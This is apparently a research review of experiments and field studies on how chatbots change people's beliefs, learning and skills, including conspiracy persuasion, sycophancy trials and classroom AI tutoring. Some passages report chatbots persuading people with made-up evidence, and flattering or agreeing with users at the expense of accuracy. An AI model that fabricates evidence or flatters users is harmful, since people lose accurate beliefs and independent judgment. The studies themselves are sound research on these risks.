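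Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes another lasting loss, among students who could ask an AI for help at any time while training at a game. They were still behind weeks after the training ended. In interviews, students said they knew that too much help would hurt their learning. One said, "Using the option won't win me games ..." Students still asked for help when they reached a difficult position, so warning people about the harm may not be enough to change their behavior.

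## Experiments on how people revise their beliefs

People often ask chatbots about things they already have a view on, such as whether a supplement works or whether a news photo is genuine. Changing their minds because of the answer isn't harmful in itself, since a person who quickly drops a false belief after asking a chatbot is better off than one who deliberates at length and keeps it. Researchers therefore need a standard for telling a good change of mind from a bad one.

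A good revision moves a person's belief toward the truth, by an amount that fits the evidence and the source's track record. The person should also be able to state the reasons for the new belief and use them later, such as when someone raises an objection or a similar question comes up.

For a question with two possible answers, it is possible to calculate how far an AI's disagreement should move someone. If the person is right, the AI must be wrong, and if the person is wrong, the AI must be right. Assuming that their errors are independent:

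odds that the person is right, after the advice = odds before × (chance that the AI is wrong ÷ chance that it is right)

Someone who is 80% sure of an answer has odds of 4 to 1. If an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and the person should switch. If the AI is right half the time, its disagreement carries no information, and the person should stay at 80%. If it is right only 10% of the time, its disagreement should raise their confidence to about 97%. A good argument can justify a different change, because it gives the person evidence beyond the AI's record.

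To measure revision, researchers record people's answers and confidence, give them advice, and record both again. On a scale that runs from certainty in A, through no preference, to certainty in B, someone who goes from 60% confident in A to 40% confident in B has moved half the length. Some changes can happen without advice, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time. Experiments on strong beliefs therefore need a comparison group that gets no advice on the question.

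### Learning from an AI's record

In four experiments with 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants, Jones and colleagues tested whether people take an AI's track record into account (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant.

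In the third experiment, randomly chosen participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the rest did not. About half of all participants received a one-line hint instead of the conversation. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer made a mistake.

| Share who switched to the AI's answer | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
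|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People clearly used the record when they had feedback. Without feedback, they did not clearly use it, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

The 67% error rate is high, given that these people gave up a correct answer in which they had been about 95% confident on average. But they had some reason to defer. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and this chatbot had just been right four times in a row. Participants could not have known that its behavior would change on the fifth question.

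The first experiment gives better evidence of unreasonable trust. Everyone received feedback, so those with the unhelpful chatbot knew that it had been wrong all four times. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer to the last question. They had been very unsure about that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% of people would switch on such questions by chance. The group had only 37 people, so the size of the difference from chance is uncertain.

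Across all the groups in that experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The chatbot was right on only about half of these questions, so accuracy had little room to rise and such a large rise in confidence was unwarranted.

The second experiment gave no feedback, and the helpful and unhelpful chatbots persuaded people about equally often at the end (90% and 89%). On the earlier questions, where participants felt surer of their own answers, they resisted the unhelpful chatbot more often. They apparently rejected individual claims without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

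### Conversation, flattery and the pull of the truth

In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers and hints changed 17%. A bare answer therefore seems much less persuasive than one that comes with arguments. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the instructions said the hints came from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversations were with "an advisor".

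Arguments could help people if true claims were easier to defend than false ones. Across all four experiments, chatbots persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood, counting only conversations where the AI's record could not explain the difference. The truth's advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident beforehand and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where the truth had almost no advantage.

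In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant instead of a chatbot. People ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. On the last question, the chatbot's success rate was 90% if it had a helpful record and 55% if it had been right half the time. The same difference in record barely affected human advisors' success (51% and 45%). Human advisors did much better when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood (65% against 33%). The chatbot's difference between the two was smaller (78% against 63%) and could be due to chance. The human advisors were not experts. They argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned, often against their own view, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's.

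Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with persuading people. The odds that a chatbot would persuade someone were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its opening message. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, and a chatbot may flatter people who already seem ready to agree.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Each additional standard deviation of the trait was associated with a persuasion rate about 4 percentage points lower. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, such people did better when the chatbot was faulty, mainly because they consulted it less. Here they couldn't avoid the conversation, so the trait may also help people judge what they read. People who rated their own expertise in the subject more highly were not detectably harder to persuade.

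### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbots to defend false answers, but an AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) follows up the same researchers' 2024 experiments. In those experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot responded to their reasons. Their belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later.

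The new paper asks what causes the effect, using two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, participants' average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, a drop of 10.9 points. The researchers then varied the conversation:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
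| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so tone and length may still matter somewhat. The version without facts also lacked sources and precision, so the result doesn't show which part of the evidence produces the effect.

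The second experiment used a newer model and added a group who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in this group and by 14.6 points after the standard conversation. The tendency to give a milder rating the second time therefore explains little of the change. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, most of the effect of the standard conversation.

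These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI answers generally replace thinking. If people had responded only to the chatbot's authority, their beliefs should have changed about as much without the facts. People with little trust in AI also changed their beliefs considerably, and *Just the Facts* cites an experiment in which the effect was similar when people thought they were talking to a human expert. That experiment is evidence that people weren't deferring to the chatbot just because it was a machine, but they could still have been deferring to its apparent expertise.

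Average belief in the second experiment was still 66 after the standard conversation, and only 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. If most of these theories have overwhelming evidence against them, people's belief in them fell by much less than it should have.

### The same method works for false claims

People can respond to evidence without being able to tell whether it is real. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued either for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments the researchers allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, the chatbot lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. An automated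 fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after a conversation with a chatbot that made up evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

Corrections also worked well on average. In the first experiment, they lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. But people who followed whichever AI they had heard from last would show the same pattern. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard the arguments in favor.

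Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The rise was smaller partly because in some conversations the chatbot ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that seemed suspicious out of context.

Safeguards differed between companies. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised people's belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. People couldn't check the model's claims during the conversation, so whether they moved toward the truth depended heavily on which model they used.

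### Judging the next headline

Someone who has learned from good evidence should be able to apply what they learned again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week test of this with 67 people at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each an image with a headline, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

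In one study, talking with a chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed every item that the AI misclassified, so someone who accepted all its verdicts would have got nearly everything right. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The gain shows that people accepted good advice, but it doesn't measure how much they thought about it.

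Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. The researchers see this as a sign that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation, but the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. If people had lost a lasting skill, they should have done clearly worse at that point too. The drop after the conversations could come from tiredness or from waiting for help that was no longer there. The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could explain some of the drop. It is safer to conclude that people learned no detectable skill from the conversations, even though the conversations were very good at correcting them.

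The chatbot's style may have mattered. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary of the study, reports that people did worse on their own when the chatbot gave the answer away at once or mainly presented facts, and better when it asked focused questions and guided them through the reasoning. Guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy on fakes before AI help (0.46), while giving the answer away at the start correlated with lower accuracy (−0.31). During the conversations, guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy, but that correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

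These correlations have a serious flaw. The chatbot saw each person's first judgment and was told to correct wrong judgments and reinforce right ones. People who were bad at spotting fakes would therefore get more corrections, even if the style of the conversation had no effect on them.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared advice styles more directly. Its 98 participants judged 40 claims, could ask for advice written in one of eight styles, and could then revise their answer and confidence. Accuracy rose most with step-by-step explanations and direct answers. But each style always appeared with the same five claims, so some styles may have had easier claims. The experiment also measured accuracy only on the claim being judged, where a direct answer has an obvious advantage, and not on later claims without advice.

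### More confidence without more truth

AI can also change how strongly someone holds a belief without changing the belief itself. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that such agreement can make even a perfectly logical person overconfident.

Their experiment used a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose someone thinks "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, asks for another example, and is given 8-10-12. That sequence is more likely under the first rule, which allows fewer sequences. If it is ten times as likely, the odds move to 10 to 1 in favor of that rule, and a second example of the same kind moves them to 100 to 1. This reasoning is sound if the examples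 are a random sample of what the true rule allows. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the person's guess will offer 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the person grows more certain without learning anything about the rule.

The 557 participants tried to find a rule, which was "any even numbers". Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% found it, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot picked examples to confirm their guess. With an ordinary chatbot, given no instructions about which examples to pick, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose about as much as with a deliberately sycophantic one. With a chatbot told to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery was not the main problem. Of those who saw examples chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with confirming examples.

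Similar effects appear in personal matters, where there is no correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people told an AI about conflicts they had with other people. Sycophantic replies made them surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again, so users may not correct the problem by choosing a less sycophantic one.

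People don't always take an AI's agreement at face value. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. The advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The researchers attribute this to users discounting the flattery on average while still picking up useful information. The result is evidence against the fear that sycophantic advice always pushes people to extremes, though it doesn't show that the advice moved them closer to the truth.

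### Changed beliefs and borrowed reasons

The concept of belief offloading helps describe how a person can end up with a true belief and suitable confidence but no reasons of their own. Guingrich and colleagues give three conditions for it: the AI's output helps cause the belief, the person reasons or acts on it, and it lasts. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket store it names, and keeps shopping there, though a cheaper store would have suited their values better. If the newcomer had asked about prices and distances and then chosen a store themselves, they would have offloaded only the search.

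Those conditions are too broad to identify a loss of judgment. Someone who examines a chatbot's evidence, gives up a conspiracy theory and still rejects it two months later could meet all of them. It is more useful to distinguish, as Guingrich and colleagues also do, between people who use an AI for research but decide for themselves and people who believe something mainly because the AI endorsed it. The second group may be unable to explain in their own terms what they believe and why. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

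Most of the experiments measured beliefs or confidence and found that AI can change both within minutes. They provide much less evidence about people's reasons. *Just the Facts* comes closest to measuring these. In its first experiment, people explained in a sentence or two why the AI had or had not persuaded them. Among the 584 whose belief fell and who gave usable explanations, most cited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But saying that the facts were convincing is easier than recalling them or defending them against an objection. Jones and colleagues also asked for a reason with each revised answer, but their main analyses concern answers and confidence.

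Rani and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new cases and found no improvement. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write social media posts to see whether they would act on a new belief. People whom an AI had argued out of a theory became much less willing to post in its favor, while those whom it had argued into one became only slightly more willing, if at all. The second group may have feared for their reputations or held the new belief too weakly to defend it in public. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask people weeks later to explain the belief in private and answer an unfamiliar objection, without AI help.

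## Field studies in schools, clinics and workplaces

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, and participants lost little by being wrong. Outside these experiments, a student who lets a chatbot do the homework can fail an exam, and a doctor who has grown used to AI can miss a tumor. Field studies follow such people for weeks, months or years where they would use AI anyway, which leaves time for habits to form and skills to fade.

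Researchers have less control over who uses AI and how in field studies. They often can't see what students asked a chatbot, or whether the comparison group was using a different one at home. Nearly all the studies below measure learning or skill rather than thinking, so they provide only indirect evidence about deliberation. Students may do badly on an exam because they thought less while studying, but also because the AI's explanations were wrong or because they stopped going to class.

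### Ten years of math practice

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, an online program for practicing and testing math that more than four million students use each year. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the program. They had no record of who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. For a graph problem, the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students are using chatbots, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

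estimated shift = change in time on word problems − change in time on graph problems

Anything that affects both kinds equally, such as a weaker group of students or a redesigned website, cancels out.

Across 3.2 million attempts, college students' time on word problems had fallen by 27% relative to graph problems eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. This age pattern makes sense if chatbots are the cause, because older students do more of their work unsupervised and on their own devices. An earlier trend probably doesn't explain the drop, since high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems before the release.

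The large figures are estimates for the end of the period, based on the assumption that the gap widened steadily. When the researchers instead modeled a single drop at the release, they got 10% for college and 14% for high school. These figures are closer to an average over the whole period.

More than 400 American colleges use the same placement test to assign new students to math courses. Time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems among students who took the test unsupervised, but didn't change among those who were supervised.

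The researchers measured lasting knowledge using the one in 30 test questions that are chosen at random. When students were supervised, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who previously had a 60% chance of being right, that would mean a drop to about 53%. When students were unsupervised, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because they could use a chatbot during the test.

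The knowledge result is much less certain than the one on study time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled which questions counted as word problems. A change at least this large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

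### Did the students surrender?

The paper calls this pattern a population-level indicator of cognitive surrender. Students are almost certainly using chatbots on word problems, because it is hard to think of anything else that would speed up only the problems that are easy to paste, and only when nobody is watching. But average times don't show how closely students looked at the chatbot's answers. Given how the researchers average, a 27% fall could mean that students took a tenth of the usual time on one attempt in seven, which copying would explain, and worked as before on the rest. It could also mean that everyone worked 27% faster because they asked for a hint when they got stuck, which might be efficient delegation.

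If students were only delegating work efficiently, they should not know less afterward. The case that they surrendered their own thinking to AI therefore depends heavily on the finding that they did know less, which is the weakest part of the evidence. The study-time data and the placement data come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who sped up are the ones who learned less.

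The researchers say they can identify no other explanation that fits the whole pattern, including the opposite results with and without supervision, but a combination of two causes might. If students' reading got worse over these years for unrelated reasons, such as school closures during the pandemic, they would do worse on word problems than on graph problems in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests, copying from a chatbot could more than make up for the weaker reading. Both results would then appear even if using chatbots for practice did no harm.

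Some evidence counts against this alternative. Weaker readers would probably need longer for word problems, but times in the supervised tests stayed flat. Knowledge also showed no downward trend before 2023, although those data start only in mid-2020. Lost learning is probably the better explanation, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison will also get harder, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser, so graph problems no longer prevent AI use.

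Grades show a similar pattern but are an even weaker measure of learning. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes a study by Hausman and colleagues of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT's release, grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mainly on take-home work, relative to other courses. Hausman and colleagues think AI was replacing students' effort, which is plausible, but higher grades on take-home work don't show that the students knew less.

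### An ordinary chatbot and one restricted to hints

A randomized trial can separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same years. *Generative AI can harm learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with about 1,000 high school students (a later version appeared in a scientific journal in 2025). During math practice sessions, one group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

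| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot restricted to hints | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes, so if the group without AI averaged 50 points on the exam, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 41.5. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* notes that the group without AI had no computers either. Computers alone are unlikely to explain the loss, because the hints group also had them and did no worse than the group without AI.

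Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Missed practice could explain the whole loss, as it could in the shorter experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues.

The result for the hints group is in some ways more surprising, because these students scored more than twice as well in practice as students without AI but learned no more. Practice scores with AI are therefore almost useless as a measure of learning, even when the AI avoids giving answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized the chatbot wouldn't give them the answers.

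The trial doesn't cleanly compare hints with answers, because the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers gave the restricted one the correct solution to each problem, while the ordinary one had to work out the solutions itself and got about half of them right. Some students may have learned wrong methods from it. A current model would rarely make mistakes in high school math, so students would be less likely to learn wrong methods but more tempted to copy.

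### Three trials that disagree

Three large randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the results, and *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, in remedial math sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant based on GPT-4o that answered questions from course materials at an American university.

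| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | American university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 schools | Below-grade-level students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| What the AI did | Mostly asked guiding questions | Withheld answers and gave hints | Usually answered directly |
| Who started its use | Teachers, during lessons | Mostly students, during math sessions | Students, whenever they liked |
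| Actual use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever tried it |
| Outcome | Math test run by an outside organization | District's standard math test | Final course grades |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

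The negative result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students used the assistant, and that 40% of those had only one session. If the assistant affected only its users, an overall loss of 0.29 standard deviations would require an average loss of almost 2 standard deviations among them (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do.

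The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if its presence encouraged them to use other chatbots. Liu, Sweet and colleagues also found that recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But so few students used the assistant that it is unlikely to have replaced that much activity either. A simpler explanation is that the instructors differed. The researchers randomly assigned only 30 of them, so harsher graders or instructors who set fewer online activities could have ended up with the assistant by chance. The estimate for all courses is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

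In Tennessee, students probably used the AI too little for it to help or harm them much. They wrote to Khanmigo in a median of 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest share, 39%, gave bare answers to Khanmigo's questions. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were about what Khan Academy practice produces without AI. The comparison students often had other math software, so the trial can't isolate what the tutor added.

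The Sierra Leone trial had the most use and the most structure. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Students mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. The trial tested these features as a package against ordinary lessons, so any of them could have helped. Some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, more than all the math lessons scheduled in eight weeks, so some students may simply have had more math. Students who started out stronger gained the most, so the program could widen gaps within a class.

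Level of education doesn't explain the split. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't have raised those scores by using AI during the test.

The most likely explanation for the differing results is that AI helps when teachers build it into the lesson and does little when students only have the option of using it. Whether the AI gives answers also seems to matter, since the ordinary chatbot harmed students in Bastani and colleagues' trial and the restricted one did not. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and there are too few trials, with too many differences between them, to test it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in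 higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that subject, length of study, type of task and choice of chatbot did not significantly explain why results differ.

### What test scores can reveal about thinking

None of these trials measured how hard students thought, and learning can change even if deliberation doesn't. If Gemini explained fractions better than an overstretched teacher could, students would learn more from the same amount of thought. Deliberation can also fall without harming learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave undergraduates access to AI while they learned a new topic. Access raised their test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain persisted a week later. Part of the gain came from spending less time writing and more time looking for information, so a measure of writing effort alone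 would have shown a decline.

A second trial in Tennessee comes closer to measuring deliberation because it recorded each step of students' practice. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school students to the same practice program with or without an AI tutor. In the first exercise, students with the tutor completed about one question fewer and spent about 1.6 minutes longer per question. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

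This looks like the opposite of crowding out, though some of the extra time went into reading the tutor's messages. The extra time led to little measurable learning. Among students who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of problem they had practiced, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores were essentially the same on the matching problem they hadn't practiced.

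A fall in unaided scores is therefore a reason to suspect that students thought less, especially if they also spent less time on the work, but it can't show how much less. Students whose scores stayed the same may also have thought less, if the thinking they skipped wouldn't have taught them anything.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Studies of doctors can test whether AI erodes skills that people already have. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the centers performed colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date of the examination.

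Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the additional patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture.

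The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than without AI in the same months but less than before the software arrived. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as the comparison within those months suggests, one would expect it to have raised detection above the earlier rate. Something else may have lowered detection throughout the period after the software arrived, or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that AI only partly made up for it.

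Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and these doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI was the cause, they may have come to rely on the software to mark spots and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be a lapse of attention, which might be much easier to reverse than lost ability. Researchers could distinguish the two by withdrawing the software for several months and checking whether detection recovers. To rule out other causes, they could introduce the software at different centers on randomly chosen dates.

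### Tutors who work with AI

Field experiments at work usually measure output, such as how many tasks people finish. Few record whether people check the AI's work, and fewer test what people can do without the AI. Two trials with human tutors come close to measuring these things.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to students who were stuck on a math problem, and a human tutor had to revise each draft until it was good enough to send. According to *Research Notes*, the tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with little or no editing. They evidently did not approve everything, but this figure does not show how carefully they read the drafts. If three-quarters of the drafts were good, a 76% approval rate could result from excellent judgment or from editing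 every fourth message at random.

The tutors accepted most of the AI's drafts, which looks like efficient delegation, and the students' results suggest that this did little harm. Students who got AI-drafted messages solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The researchers could have tested whether the tutors would catch a bad draft by including some faulty ones and having a second person stop any that the tutors approved.

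*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a tool that suggests replies to tutors during online sessions. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the tool, and the gain was 9 points for students of tutors with low ratings. Tutors with the tool also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. They may have learned to do this from the suggestions, or passed the suggestions on without much thought. The trial didn't test the tutors without the tool. Switching it off for a few weeks would show whether they had become better teachers.

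## Surveys and records of real conversations

Field trials take months, and each usually covers one school subject or one kind of job. A survey can cover hundreds of jobs, and a company that runs a chatbot can sort through a million conversations from a single week. Surveys and conversation records describe everyday AI use more directly than experiments with puzzles. But the people they cover choose when to use AI, so neither source can show how much those people would have thought without it.

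The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for emerging AI risks in general. Evidence is slow to appear and hard to assess, so governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Surveys and chat records can give governments evidence sooner than long trials can, but it is weak evidence about causes.

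### What workers mean by critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks, such as writing a pamphlet for diabetes patients or finding the laws that apply to a case. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do it and that they could do it themselves.

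Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. For each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high (for example, a 43% chance instead of 60%). For each extra point of self-confidence, the odds were about 30% higher.

Respondents mostly used "critical thinking" to mean ensuring that the AI's output was good enough. They included checking whether code ran, comparing claims with outside sources, rewording prompts, and changing the tone of a text. A nurse checked her pamphlet against her hospital's guidelines, and a researcher toned down an abstract in which ChatGPT had called his work "groundbreaking". This use of the term only partly overlaps with deliberation, since someone can fix a report's tone without questioning its conclusion, or think hard about a problem before opening the chatbot and not mention it in the survey.

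Respondents also spent less effort finding information, solving problems and producing drafts, and more on verifying answers, fitting them into their own work and steering the AI. They said that AI reduced the effort of understanding and organizing ideas in 79% of the tasks where this was relevant, but reduced the effort of evaluating quality in only 55%. For 16% of tasks, they said that evaluation took more effort. One lawyer had to spend time checking legal claims because the chatbot made things up to support his argument.

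Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean that people think as much as before but find it easier, that they hand the thinking to the AI, or that they think less. Some respondents also seem to have confused less effort on the task with less effort on critical thinking. The 59% figure has no counterpart for work without AI, so it can't be used to estimate crowding out.

The link with confidence in AI could reflect good judgment if people are most confident where the AI is most reliable, since they should check less there. One respondent didn't think critically about making a passage sound professional because ChatGPT could do that "without difficulty". But other respondents assumed that the AI's information was always true, which is a poor reason not to check. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the AI's work, so they couldn't separate justified confidence from overtrust.

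Respondents also skipped the checks for reasons other than trust. Some had no time, including a sales representative who risked losing the job for missing a daily quota. Others didn't know enough about the subject to judge the answer. The AI may have replaced little deliberation for them, because they couldn't have done the task well alone either.

### Questionnaires for self-examination

Some questionnaires ask about AI habits in general instead of particular tasks. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes a free online self-check that covers reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. Most of its questions ask how often a person did something in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and the tool converts the average in each area to a scale from 0 to 100:

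offloading reading = average item score ÷ 4 × 100

An average of 2 gives a reading of 50, which the tool labels "moderate". Alam chose the cutoffs for readability and says there is no evidence that the scores are reliable or valid. Researchers have validated other questionnaires, including one on AI dependence with a section on cognitive dependence. But even a validated questionnaire can record only the habits people notice. PAUSE tries to reduce this problem with two short tasks, such as finding the flaw in a research claim, but one question can't reveal much about a person's reasoning.

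### A correlation with errors in its tables

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, analyzed survey answers from 666 people in the United Kingdom and reported that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. The survey had 23 questions on background, AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. Some came from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test with 50 items, so Gerlich can have used only a small part of it. Others asked people to rate their own critical thinking, so the scores partly reflect how people see themselves.

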